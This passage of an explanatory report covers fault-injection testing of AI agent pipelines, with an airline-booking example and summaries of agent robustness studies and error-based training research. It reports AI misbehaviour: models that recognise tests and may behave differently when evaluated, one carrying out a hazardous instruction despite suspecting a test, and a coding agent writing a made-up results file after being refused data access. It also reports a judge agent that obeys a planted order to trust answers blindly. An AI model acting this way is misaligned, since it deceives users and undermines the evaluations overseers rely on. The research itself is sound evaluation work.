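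Simulated tools can distort the results even when the fault is realistic. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated versions of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark with the real ones, using 50 recorded interactions. Tools simulated from the documentation alone returned generic error messages instead of the server's own codes and formats. An agent's response to an error depends on the content of the message, so a test with such tools may measure its response to messages the real server never sends.

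Differences between a simulated environment and the real one can cause large errors in estimated failure rates. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had a new OpenAI model write the next reply, and used the results to predict how often it would misbehave after release. Their largest error was for a behaviour they call calculator hacking, for which they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the two environments, including tools that depend on outside data. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

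*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that simulating users with language models creates an "easy mode" that inflates agents' success rates. He and colleagues used a simulated customer too, so their rates may not carry over to real conversations.

### Agents that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently from one that doesn't. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment, such as unrealistic tool responses. Fault injection could cause either kind. Moving a flight is an ordinary request, but a return flight that departs before the outbound one might look planted.

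Recent models are good at spotting simulations when asked. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studied safety tests in which a second model plays the user and writes the tool responses. The tested model saw one transcript from such a test and one from real use, and picked the more realistic one. A perfect simulation would be picked half the time. With the standard method, Claude Opus 4.8 picked the simulation 2% of the time and GPT-5.5 picked it 1% of the time. When the simulating model revised each step in response to criticism, these figures rose to only 7% and 6%.

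This comparison probably overstates how often a model notices a test while working, because the question itself suggests that it might be in one. Counting the runs in which a model mentions its suspicion understates how often this happens, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also points out that recognising a test is separate from acting on it.

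*SayDo* (November 2026) gives some evidence on both points from models that control a simulated robot. In episodes with a hazardous task and visible reasoning, the model seemed to suspect a test 19% of the time when there was a single exchange and 6% of the time when it kept acting and observing. Most of the suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The paper nonetheless finds that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that the situation was probably a test and that refusing might be correct, then carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

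None of this research measured whether agents recognize fault-injection tests. A reasonable guess is that recognizing a test would act like the warning prompt in ToolMaze, which improved most agents' handling of faults. If so, agents would look more careful in tests than they are in use, and passing a test would be weaker evidence of reliability, though a failure would still be good evidence of a weakness. Placing the injector in front of real tools in a sandbox should make the test harder to recognize, since every result except the faulty one is then genuine.

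### From surviving faults to being reliable

If an assistant survives every fault that a tester injects, how strongly that supports calling it reliable depends on how likely the faults were to expose its flaws. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2018) sets a minimum requirement: data don't support a claim if the method was practically guaranteed to produce agreement even if the claim were false. A claim gains support when it passes a severe test, one that would probably have exposed its flaws if it had any.

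For example, one claim might be that the airline assistant announces a change only when the change has happened. A flawed assistant repeats the change tool's output, whereas a sound one reads the reservation before announcing the change.

| Run | Flawed assistant | Sound assistant | Value as evidence for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: the change goes through | Passes | Passes | A pass shows nothing |
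| Easy fault: the tool returns "change refused" | Passes | Passes | A pass shows nothing |
| Hard fault: the tool reports success but saves nothing | Fails | Passes | A pass is strong support |
| Impossible fault: as above, and the reservation reader also shows the new flight | Fails | Fails | A failure shows nothing |

A test is severe only in relation to a particular flaw, so the easy fault is still a good test of a different claim, that the assistant reports refusals honestly. The last row shows why a hard test can be uninformative. He and colleagues ran a similar test in which they made the reservation data agree with the false confirmation. All 56 runs relied on the report, compared with 47 of 56 before the change.

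Their other results show that a hard fault can reveal differences between models that don't appear in clean runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna had both solved the clean version of every task in which they later faced a false confirmation. With the fault, DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on the false confirmation in all 30 of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in one of 29.

Luna's result came from a setup that included a cue to read the reservation again. When He and colleagues removed the cue and reran the false-confirmation cases on four of the models, including Luna, all 115 runs relied on the false report. Luna had passed a severe test, but only of how it behaves with the cue.

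Testers can measure how severe a test is. Mayo describes stepping on three scales after a trip and finding a gain of about four pounds on each. The result is convincing partly because the same scales correctly register three one-pound books. In fault injection, an assistant with a known flaw can serve the same purpose as the books. If a version that never reads the reservation still passes, the test is too weak. Repeating the test helps catch intermittent flaws. An assistant that checks the reservation half the time has a 50% chance of passing one run with the hard fault and a 3% chance of passing five in a row.

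An agent may also pass by luck. Kwok and colleagues checked whether agents that named the right cause of a fault had looked at the evidence for it. Seven commercial models were right 48% of the time on average, but in 18% of their correct answers they had opened less than half of the relevant material. Checking the trace as well as the answer makes the test more severe, because an agent can no longer pass by guessing.

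Even severe tests don't rule out faults they don't test for. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes an agent memory system that passed all eleven of its fault-injection scenarios. A month of use on two machines then turned up ten failures, all of which had been present while the scenarios passed. Two were mistakes in an earlier version of the paper, and the other eight were in the system. All ten had the same form, an output whose meaning did not match its label, and none of the eleven scenarios tested for that.

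Adding more tests has limited benefit. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) reports an objection to Mayo's approach of testing a large claim piece by piece. The more pieces there are, the less likely they are to all pass, even if the large claim is true. An assistant with a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent fault tests has only a 36% chance of passing them all, so requiring a perfect record would reject most assistants of that quality.

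Mayo distinguishes between convergent and linked arguments. If three scales give the same weight for an object, their readings converge, and together they are more trustworthy than any one of them. Several different tests for false confirmations would support each other in the same way. The claim that an assistant handles all 20 faults is linked, because one unhandled fault makes it false, and passing a timeout test doesn't make up for a missing test of stale data. Mayo also asks researchers to report what they have probed poorly. For an assistant that has passed only the hard test above, that would include stale timetables, delayed requests, two faults at once, and false confirmations without a cue to check.

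## Which pipelines tolerate faults, and why

When fault injection exposes a weakness, the airline's developers can try using a different model, rearranging the steps and agents so that something catches or bypasses the fault, or changing how the pipeline reports errors to the model. If the flight search times out, for example, a strong model may search again without being told to. A second search tool may supply the flights instead. Or the pipeline may report the timeout as temporary, so that even a weak model retries.

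The customer gets the 13:40 flight in all three cases, so the success rate alone can't show where the fault tolerance came from. To find out, a tester has to change one of the three and keep the other two fixed. Comparisons between finished agent products usually change all three at once.

### Faults in the model's own replies

AgentChaos tampers with what the model returns, whereas most of the injectors described so far tamper with what a tool returns. It can replace the model's reply with a server error or a timeout, empty it, cut it off at 30% of its length, garble its characters or put it in the wrong format. Each of these six faults can affect either the text of the reply or the tool call in it, and can occur once, on the first three calls, on a random 30% of calls, or on every call. That makes 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 configurations. Nine more vary the fault's position and eight combine several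 problems, for a total of 65.

*Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, the AgentChaos web page, reports results for five agent systems and four models. MapCoder is a pipeline that passes a programming problem through five agents in sequence. In MAD several agents debate the answer, in AutoGen two agents converse, and EvoMAC divides up the work and revises it over several rounds. According to *AgentChaos*, IntelligentDDS's code repository for the tool, the developers rebuilt every system on the same Google toolkit and left out runs in which the fault never took effect.

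The table shows how far each system's success rate fell on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The figures are percentage points, averaged over the fault configurations.

| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Seed 1.8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 | 47.8 |
| MAD | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 | 19.8 |
| AutoGen | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 | 19.1 |
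| EvoMAC | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 | 20.6 |

In the project page's own figures, only MapCoder keeps the same rank with all four models. This contradicts the page's claim that the ranking is identical for every model. The page also concludes that architecture determines robustness rather than the model. EvoMAC lost the least of the four systems with Claude, but more than MAD and AutoGen with each of the other models. The average losses of these three systems are within 1.5 points of each other, while MAD's loss varies by 6.5 points across models. For these three, the choice of model matters at least as much as the choice of system.

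The argument that architecture matters therefore depends on MapCoder, which also lost the most on all six benchmarks that the page lists for Claude. A gap of nearly 30 points is too large and consistent to be luck, but a single pipeline can't show that pipelines in general are fragile. MapCoder also has more agents than the others. If it makes more model calls per task, a fault that affects 30% of calls will occur more often in its runs. The fifth system, a single agent called Mini-SE, lost only 0.87 points, but on a different benchmark of large software tasks, and a system that solves few tasks without faults can't lose many points.

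Truncated replies did more harm than crashes. When the model's provider returns an error or times out, the agent system detects the failure and repeats the call. But a reply that stops a third of the way through still looks like text, so the next agent builds on it. Attempts to diagnose faults afterwards correctly identified truncation only 4.3% of the time.

When the fault hit every call, the gap between the systems disappeared. Another round of debate or revision can correct a bad reply only if that round gets a good one.

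### How a check stops an error and a chain passes it on

Suppose the airline splits its assistant into four agents. One finds flights, one picks the best, one books it and one writes the email. The first agent writes "Thursday" where the customer said Wednesday. If each agent reads only the message from the agent before it, nothing the later agents read contradicts the wrong day. The second agent picks the best Thursday flight, the third books it correctly and the fourth describes it accurately in the email.

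Now add a checker that compares the chosen flight with the customer's original request and sends any mismatch back. If it notices a share d of such errors, and sending the work back fixes a share r of those, then

share of errors that get through = 1 − d × r

With d = 0.8 and r = 0.9, 28% of faults get through. A second checker would lower this to about 8% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Their mistakes probably won't be independent if both checkers use the same model and read the same text.

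Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, tested checks and chains with 15 types of fault, which they planted in three places.

| Where the fault enters | Types of fault |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Confused roles; an order to trust another agent blindly; a contradictory request; a vague request |
| An agent's output or memory | A plan nobody can carry out; missing key details; invented facts; the wrong tool; a wrong input value; a malformed tool call; lost memory; an overlong context |
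| Message traffic | A message that returns to its sender; a flood of copies; a message to the wrong agents |

The experiments used three systems, each run with GPT-5 and with the weaker DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT imitates a software company, with agents that work in a fixed order and share a pool of messages. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge agent sends doubtful answers back for correction. In Camel, two agents shop online by talking to each other. The score counts only the tasks a system solves without a fault, and is the share of those it still solves when a fault is injected.

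When given a plan that could not be carried out, MetaGPT still solved 44% of the tasks it had solved without the fault using DeepSeek-V3, and 56% using GPT-5. Table-Critic still solved more than 89% with both models. Jia and colleagues credit its correction loop and conclude that such loops neutralise over 40% of the faults that ruin linear workflows. But MetaGPT wrote code and Table-Critic read tables, so the systems differed in task as well as architecture. Each system also attempted each task only once per condition, and some of the lost tasks would have failed on a second attempt even without a fault.

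Jia and colleagues disabled Table-Critic's check by telling its judge to trust every answer unconditionally, and then inserted errors into the answers. With GPT-5, the system kept only 6% of its solved tasks, because the judge obeyed and the correction loop never started. With DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model, it kept 71%, because the judge often ignored the instruction. When the fault was an invented fact in MetaGPT, GPT-5 did better, keeping 45% compared with 23% for DeepSeek-V3. A stronger model seems to help when recovery requires spotting a contradiction, but to hurt when it requires disobeying a bad instruction.

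Contradictory and vague requests did severe damage even with a judge. Table-Critic kept between 17% and 41% of its tasks, and MetaGPT kept no more than 14%. Table-Critic's judge probably had little basis for evaluating an answer, since it would check the answer against the same faulty request.

Ordinary code was almost perfect at handling the faults it was written for. MetaGPT discards repeated and misdirected messages before any agent reads them, and it still completed over 93% of its tasks when Jia and colleagues disrupted the message traffic. The other two systems have no message layer to disrupt, so this result can't be used to compare MetaGPT with them.

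### A second route for the evidence

Zhou and colleagues separated the effect of the architecture from that of the task by running three arrangements of agents on the same 100 tasks with the same three models. In the sequential arrangement, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that decides. In the hierarchical arrangement, a supervisor delegates the work and checks the evidence itself. The "flat" arrangement is the sequential one plus a branch that carries a copy of the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent.

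Across 15,882 runs in which a fault took effect, the flat arrangement succeeded 53.0% of the time, the sequential one 3.3%, and the hierarchical one 3.2%.

Part of this gap comes from the experiment's design. Five of the six fault conditions in the main experiment affected the message that carries the worker's evidence, and the flat arrangement's extra branch carries a copy made before the fault. When Zhou and colleagues dropped that message, the flat arrangement's success rate was over 66 points higher than the others'. When they disrupted an earlier message, such as the request to the worker or the result of a tool call, the advantage was less than one point, because both branches depended on the same damaged information.

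The scoring also widens the gap. In some tasks, a run passes only if the expected evidence reaches the end of the pipeline. In one run, a message arrived without three required fields. The verifier accepted it and the final answer matched the expected one, but the run counted as a failure. A 3% success rate therefore doesn't mean that the agents gave wrong answers 97% of the time.

A second route helps if it carries information the fault hasn't affected. In the airline example, a second copy of the flight-search agent's message would help if the first were lost, but not if the search had returned flights for the wrong day.

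Zhou and colleagues also ran 1,408 faulted cases in every combination of arrangement and model to compare the effect of changing each. Switching to the flat arrangement rescued between 19% and 27% of failures, while switching models rescued between 0.2% and 4.5%. This is better evidence for architecture than the AgentChaos table, because the tasks and faults stayed the same. The comparison still favors architecture, however, because the flat arrangement happens to suit these faults and the models often never received the evidence they needed. In the flat arrangement, where the evidence often survived, the models differed much more. Depending on the model, the faults ruined between 37% and 62% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. In Li's experiments on duplicated actions, the choice of model likewise mattered far more when a check could reveal what had happened.

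The extra branch barely reduced silent failures. Among the matched runs with complete detection records, the overall failure rate fell from 95% in the sequential arrangement to 32% in the flat one, but the share of runs that failed silently fell only from 17.6% to 16.6%. Most of these silent failures involved evidence that was incomplete or wrong but still readable.

In a smaller experiment, Zhou and colleagues tried two safeguards on 106 failed runs. The first, which resent lost messages and discarded duplicates, rescued 68% of the runs. The second, which checked the evidence for gaps and contradictions and fetched it again if necessary, rescued the remaining 32% but none of the runs that the first had rescued.

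Fetching the evidence again works only if the new copy is sound. With both safeguards in place, the sequential arrangement went from 0 to 18 successes in 18 runs when the fault corrupted only the original evidence. When the fault also corrupted the replacement, the arrangement still had no successes. The check was still useful in that case, because a pipeline that detects bad evidence can stop and report the problem even if it can't complete the task.

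### The same error in a different place

A failed tool call normally leaves an error message where the tool's result would have been. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested whether 13 open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, react differently when the same error appears elsewhere. Their software could leave the error in place or restate it in a note in the user's part of the conversation. It could also add a sentence of advice, and keep or delete the record of the failed call.

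The advice depended on the error. For a temporary failure, the model was advised to repeat the call. If the error named a bad input value, the advice was to correct it, and if nothing would help, to tell the user. Woo and colleagues turned off random word choice in the models, so any difference between two versions of a conversation came from the change the researchers had made.

The position of the error strongly affected how the models responded. In the first experiment, when a temporary error stayed in its usual place, five of six models retried the call in at most 37% of cases. When the error was in a note, the same five almost always retried or corrected the call, as appropriate.

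The note could also do harm when it replaced the record of the failed call. Llama 3.3 70B correctly gave up on a hopeless call in 95% of cases with the usual error message, but in only 2% with the note in place of the record. When the record stayed and the note followed it as a new message, the model gave up in 100% of cases. A smaller Llama model had the same problem, and even the instruction "Do not call any tool again" never stopped it in 60 attempts. For the other models, keeping or deleting the record made almost no difference on average. A developer who changes models may therefore need to test the error messages again.

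Woo and colleagues then built the safer version, which keeps the record and adds a note after it, into the program that runs the model. On ToolMaze, the success rate on explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. These gains come from the note and the advice together, so they don't measure the effect of position alone. The advice resembles ToolMaze's own warning prompt, which also told agents when to stop. For permanent faults, a pass in this experiment meant that the model had stopped, even if another route to the answer existed.

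The software had to infer the kind of error from its wording, and it gave the right advice for only 30% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, wrong advice for 4% and none for 66%. Another version, which was given the exact fault the benchmark had injected, scored a further 17 to 19 points higher, even though it left its advice in the tool's message, where advice had worked less well in the earlier experiments. Accurate information about the fault may therefore matter more than where the advice appears. The airline's developers can supply that information, because the code that calls the booking system can detect whether the system was busy or refused permission.

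On Kraishan's 24 multi-step tasks, which mix visible failures with silent corruption, the note made no measurable difference. The success rate on the visible failures changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. One reason is that the software gave no advice about missing tools, which it classed as ambiguous. Another is that the score depends on the final state after many steps, so one better decision may not change it. There may also have been little to regain, since Kraishan had found that timeouts hardly altered the final state. No such note can help with silent corruption, because there is no error to restate.

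The note had a clearer effect on honesty in a small test with a coding agent. When a data service refused access, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the note and in seven of 12 without it. In the other five, it wrote a results file whose contents it must have made up.

Advice to retry would be dangerous with the airline's change tool, because a second call could charge the customer twice. The note also puts text from a tool where the user's own words normally go, which might give a planted instruction more authority. Woo and colleagues acknowledge both risks but did not test either.

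Iannillo and colleagues provide weaker evidence about error reporting. Their larger model completed fewer faulted runs than the smaller one with all three agent programs, and the gap was widest in the two programs that pass raw error messages most directly to the model. Those programs also differ in other ways, so the messages may not be the cause.

### Why some studies find almost no loss

Rabanser and colleagues found that most models scored close to the maximum for fault robustness, while Iannillo and colleagues found that faults cut the quality of agents' work by 60%. Both results can be right because the agents faced very different tests. The table also includes ToolMaze and two of the experiments above.

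| Study | What goes wrong | How long it lasts | Ways around it | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | Mostly timeouts and other visible errors | Usually clears before the agent sees it | Repeat the call, or use another tool | Correct outcome, relative to the fault-free rate | Little or no loss for most models |
| Iannillo and colleagues | 71% visible errors, 19% wrong content, 10% late or missing replies | Nearly always the rest of the run | Very few, as the fault affects every tool | A model's grade for the answer, or zero for an unfinished run | 60% lower |
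| ToolMaze | A visible or silent fault in one tool | One call or the whole run | Another route at three of the four levels | The right response: retry, reroute or stop | From almost no loss to over 90% lower |
| AgentChaos | Missing, cut-off or garbled model replies | From one call to every call | Another round or agent in some systems | Correct answer | 15 to 49 points lower on HumanEval |
| Zhou and colleagues | Lost, late, incomplete or false messages | Mostly one handoff | A second route in the flat arrangement | Correct result, in some tasks with the expected evidence | 53% success with the second route, 3% without |

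Losses are small when the fault is visible, clears quickly and leaves another way to finish the task, and they tend to be large when any of these conditions is missing. Scoring can add to the difference, since one study can give zero to an honest report of failure that another would count as a pass.

A single agent could produce both extremes. Suppose it keeps 95% of its usual performance after a fault that clears after one call, and 33% after a fault that affects every call. With the Princeton injector, about 19% of runs with ten tool calls include a fault that reaches the agent. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, 88% of runs did. The share of its usual performance that the agent keeps in each test is then

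0.81 + 0.19 × 0.95 = 0.99 and 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.33 = 0.41

The 95% is invented, but the 33% is roughly what the agents in Iannillo and colleagues' study kept when they encountered a fault. The calculation shows that the two results are compatible, but it doesn't show that this is why they differ.

Rabanser and colleagues tested commercial models, some of them recent, while Iannillo and colleagues tested two open ones, so the difference could also be that stronger models cope better with faults. That can't be the whole explanation, because in ToolMaze the same models on the same tasks coped well with visible temporary faults and collapsed under silent ones.

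The explanation by fault type, duration, alternatives and scoring is still an inference, because none of these studies tests it. A direct test would give the same agents the same tasks under eight conditions, in which the fault is visible or silent, lasts for one call or the whole run, and leaves the agent with or without another way to finish the task. Every run would be scored both for finishing the task and for responding sensibly to the fault. If the explanation is right, the scores of both strong and weak models should drop only slightly when a visible fault lasts for one call and the agent has another way to finish, and much more under most of the other conditions. If strong models' scores drop only slightly under all eight, the studies conflict mainly because they tested different models.

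## What people learn by breaking a pipeline

Breaking a pipeline on purpose can also correct a developer's mistaken ideas about how it works. A developer may know every tool the airline assistant can call and still be wrong about what happens when one fails. As long as the tools work, the developer has no reason to notice the mistake.

### The predict, break and explain cycle

Turning a fault-injection experiment into a learning exercise takes a prediction and an explanation:

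1. Predict what the pipeline will do, step by step, and write down why.
2. Inject one fault.
3. Observe several runs.
4. Find the first step in the trace that differs from the prediction, and explain it.
5. Repair the pipeline.
6. Repeat the exercise with a variant that nobody looked at while making the repair.

A builder's prediction of what the assistant will do in a test can differ from the pass mark, which is what the assistant should do. A builder who expects the assistant to fail, and can say how, already understands something about it.

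Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond*, a chapter on training the engineers who keep its services running, describes a similar exercise that the Search team calls "Let's burn a search cluster to the ground!" Before damaging the system, the team discusses which measurements might change, and participants guess how the system will react and explain why. The team then damages the system, compares the results with the guesses and works out why those results occurred. It runs the exercise every quarter and regularly finds new bugs.

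### A wrong prediction about the airline assistant

Suppose the change tool moves the customer to the 13:40 flight and charges $25, but the confirmation is lost and the model receives only a timeout. The developer predicts that the model will read the reservation, find the new flight and stop, because the prompt includes an instruction to check before repeating a change. They expect a single charge in at least 18 of 20 runs.

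Instead, the customer pays $50 in all 20 runs, and the assistant reports a charge of $25 each time. The trace rules out the developer's first explanation, that the model ignored its instructions. The model received a record of one call to the change tool and one confirmation, with no timeout, but the injector's log shows two calls, a fifth of a second apart. The program that runs the tools had retried the failed call and passed on only the second result. The developer had added this automatic retry months earlier to deal with slow flight searches, and had forgotten that it applied to every tool.

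An error reaches the model only after the retry code stops retrying, not immediately, as the developer had imagined. A better prompt or a stronger model would therefore not have prevented the double charge.

The developer exempts the change tool from automatic retries and repeats the test, and 19 of 20 runs end with a single charge. A colleague then chooses a variant in which the email tool sends its message but the confirmation gets lost. The developer predicts one email, but the customer receives two because the exemption covers only the change tool. A better repair allows automatic retries only for tools that read data. A delayed change request could still lead to a double charge, and preventing that requires an idempotency key.

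### What a list of failure modes leaves out

A list of common agent failures would probably include "duplicate action after a lost confirmation". The developer could have read that entry and moved on, confident that the prompt already handled it. A general list would not have revealed the mistake, which concerned a few lines of code in one pipeline.

A blogger's experiment shows how easily such confidence can be misplaced. AgentKit, in *I Broke My Multi-Agent Pipeline on Purpose. All 3 Failures Were Silent*, describes breaking the handoffs between four agents that plan, write, review and publish articles. All three predictions were wrong:

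| Broken handoff | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The writer's notes lack the main surprise and the lessons learned | The writer skips those parts or reports the gap | The writer invents a surprise that contradicts the real one |
| The reviewer's comments are vague | The writer asks for clarification or edits cautiously | The writer changes four numbers, only one of them wrong, and leaves an invented statistic in place |
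| The article lacks its title and tags | The publishing step returns an error | The site accepts the article and publishes it without a title |

This is only an anecdote, from an anonymous author whose pipeline also wrote the post. But it shows why writing down a prediction is useful, since without one the author could easily have decided afterwards that the results were unsurprising.

A developer can read the 73 types of fault in the MCP taxonomy in a few minutes, but injecting them all might take weeks. A list like this is therefore a good place to find faults to inject. Google has newcomers start with postmortems, which are written analyses of past outages, but considers breaking and fixing real systems even better experience. It gives no measurements to support that ranking, so the evidence has to come from research on training.

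### Training that encourages errors

In error management training, people work on difficult tasks with little guidance, and the trainer tells them to expect errors and learn from them, using slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Keith and Frese, 2008) combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. Most of the studies taught people to use software such as word processors, and all but one assigned participants to groups at random. The comparison groups either followed step-by-step instructions or explored without encouragement to make errors.

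On average, people who had error management training scored 0.44 standard deviations higher, which puts the typical trainee ahead of about 67% of the comparison group. The effect varied considerably with the conditions:

| Studies included | Number | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Performance measured during training | 4 | −0.15 (not significant) |
| Performance measured after training | 20 | 0.56 |
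| Test tasks similar to the training tasks | 13 | 0.20 |
| Test tasks that needed a new solution | 11 | 0.80 |
| Tasks with clear feedback | 17 | 0.56 |
| Tasks with unclear feedback | 7 | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Compared with step-by-step instruction | 16 | 0.58 |
| Compared with exploration alone | 13 | 0.19 |

The large gain on new tasks is encouraging for agent builders, since the next fault they meet will probably differ from the ones they practised on. But the rows compare different sets of studies, which may differ in other ways, and the gap between clear and unclear feedback could be due to chance.

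In some studies, people given error management training did worse than the comparison group. In one on searching electronic databases, people with guided training did better by 0.73 standard deviations. A beginner may not be able to tell from a list of records whether the search was good. In another study, using a decision-making simulation, the comparison group did better by 0.44 standard deviations.

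In both error management training and breaking a pipeline, people explore actively and treat errors as information. However, the trainees learned from their own slips, in programs that usually showed the result at once. An agent that hits a silent fault may report success, so the builder needs the trace and the final database state to get clear feedback. Keith and Frese also point out that no study had measured performance on the job.

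One study suggests that reading about errors can also teach people. Two groups of trainee firefighters read accounts of incidents, but only one group's accounts included the commander's errors. That group later identified more problems in new scenarios. The study did not test whether trainees would have learned more by making the errors themselves.

### Attempting a problem before the lesson

In productive failure, students try to solve a problem before learning the concept it requires. They usually fail, and the teacher then uses their attempts to explain the concept. ETH Zurich's news release *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021) announced a meta-analysis of 53 studies, which made 166 comparisons between attempting a problem first and having the lesson first.

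Students who attempted the problem before the lesson scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on understanding the concept and applying it to new problems than students who had the lesson first. The order made no measurable difference to how well they carried out a procedure. Children in grades two to five did better with the lesson first, as did students learning general skills not tied to a subject. The benefit of attempting the problem first was greater when students produced several solutions and the teacher built on them. The meta-analysis also gives a "true" effect of 0.87, but that estimate uses only statistically significant results, so 0.36 is the safer figure.

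The release also describes a course in which about 60% of students chose to do extra exercises of this kind. Their pass rate was 20 percent higher than the historical average of 55%. This is weak evidence, because students who volunteer for extra work may be more likely to pass anyway.

Writing down a prediction is like attempting the problem before the lesson, and working through the trace is like the lesson itself, except that no teacher is there to correct a wrong explanation. The airline developer first concluded, wrongly, that the model had ignored its instructions, and someone working alone might have stopped there. Testing the explanation can help catch such mistakes. If the retry code caused the double charge, switching it off should make the second call disappear.

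Watching someone else fail can help too. *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction* (2021) found that students who observed the whole process of productive failure could use their prior knowledge to learn more from the lesson that followed. Prior knowledge made no difference to the test results of students who made the attempts themselves. An experienced developer might therefore learn a lot from a colleague's account of a failed prediction. Research on productive failure in computing is at an early stage, according to a 2025 paper on teaching Python by Suriyaarachchi, Denny and Nanayakkara, summarised in the newsletter post *productive failure*.

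### Sherlock and the faulty test station

The closest parallel comes from the US Air Force, where technicians used large test stations to service electronics from F-15 fighter jets. Trainees got little practice at repairing the stations because breakdowns were rare and the most experienced staff usually handled the difficult ones. Sherlock, a computer tutor, gave trainees a simulated station with a fault to find and let them take measurements, replace parts and ask for hints.

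In *Success in Tutoring Electronic Troubleshooting*, Parker reports the first field test of Sherlock, with 32 technicians at two bases. The researchers paired technicians of similar skill and randomly assigned one of each pair to Sherlock. That group spent an average of 20 hours on 34 problems over about three weeks, while the others continued their normal on-the-job training. Both groups started with scores around 55, and the Sherlock group finished about 20 points ahead. Its members averaged 28 months of experience but scored about as well as technicians with 114 months. Five to six months later, they were still about 15 points ahead. Some of this gain may have come simply from 20 hours of concentrated practice, which the other group did not get.

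Sherlock 2 added a review after each problem. Trainees watched a replay of their steps, compared them with an expert's solution, and diagnosed their mistakes before checking the computer's diagnosis. *Cognitive Technology Extends the Work Environment and Accelerates Learning in Complex Jobs* (Gott, 1995) reports a controlled experiment at three bases with 41 less experienced technicians and 13 experts. In the main tests, technicians talked through how they would find a fault.

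| Test problem | Without the tutor | With the tutor | Experts | Effect of the tutor in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar station, problem 1 | 59 | 95 | 85 | 1.27 |
| Familiar station, problem 2 | 58 | 91 | 86 | 1.17 |
| Unfamiliar station | 55 | 82 | 91 | 0.96 |

The tutored technicians took about as many steps as the others but replaced far fewer parts. Gott describes replacing parts as what technicians do when they have run out of ideas. An agent developer who has run out of ideas might switch models or reword the prompt without reading the trace. The tutor did not significantly reduce unsafe actions. Gott did not vary the tutor's features, so the experiment can't show whether the replay, the coaching or something else produced the gain.

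Like agent developers, Sherlock's trainees diagnosed faults in a complicated system whose workings were mostly hidden. They had some advantages, since experts had worked out the solutions and a test station is more predictable than a language model. But they also had to find a fault that someone else had chosen. Developers who inject their own faults already know what is wrong, so they practise explaining faults but not finding them. The exercise would be closer to Sherlock if a colleague chose the fault in secret.

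None of these training studies involved people who build agents. The studies covered word processors, school lessons and aircraft electronics, so we are only inferring that breaking a pipeline teaches agent builders something lasting.

### Game days and role-play

Companies that run large online services use similar exercises to train whole teams. In Google's "Wheel of Misfortune", a game master prepares an outage, often a real one from the past, and two engineers have 30 to 60 minutes to find its cause. They explain what they would check, and the game master tells them what they would see. The exercise is easy to set up because it needs no running system, but for the same reason it can't expose a mistake in the game master's own understanding. If the airline developer had been the game master, they would have said that the model received the timeout and checked the reservation, because that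 is what they expected.

Google also diverts customer traffic away from real systems, has colleagues break them, and asks engineers to repair them. *Training Site Reliability Engineers* (Petoff, van Winkel and colleagues, 2019) mentions a "breakable" photo service that volunteers built for training. It teaches troubleshooting as a series of failures, in which engineers form several hypotheses and rule them out. Google's disaster tests grew out of role-play. According to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, the engineers behind the tests had noticed that emergencies are much easier to analyse when they aren't real.

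A game day is a scheduled exercise in which a team responds to a deliberate failure as it would to a real one. AWS regularly holds them across its whole organisation. For agents, AWS recommends holding one every quarter in an environment that resembles the live system, so that the team also tests its written procedures, alerts and response under time pressure.

*Game Days for Agents*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, suggests four kinds of drill: breaking a tool, secretly switching to a weaker model, planting false information in a source, and triggering a situation that requires human intervention. Switching the model shows whether anyone would notice a drop in quality from the dashboards alone. The last drill might reveal that the emergency stop blocks new runs but lets current ones continue. At the airline, that could mean dozens more wrong bookings after someone presses the button.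 The post advises running one kind of drill at a time so the team can tell which problem caused which mistake.

### A laboratory exercise with four failures

Individual learners can start with something smaller. Lynx Cortex's *Failure mode tour* is a published lab exercise built around an agent that corrects English grammar. Learners replace the part that chooses the next step with scripted versions that misbehave:

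- One repeats the same tool call, and the agent should stop by the second step.
- One keeps choosing different calls without ever answering, and the agent should stop after eight steps and report that it ran out of budget.
- One calls a tool that doesn't exist, and the agent should report this clearly.

In another test, the agent corrects two sentences in a row, and the learner checks that no notes from the first appear in the work on the second.

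Because the misbehaviour is scripted, the first three tests give the same result every time and finish within seconds. They test the code around the model, so they can't show how a real model would react to a broken tool. The instructions also give the expected behaviour in advance, so learners have little to predict. An instructor could fix that by hiding the expected results until learners have written down their predictions.

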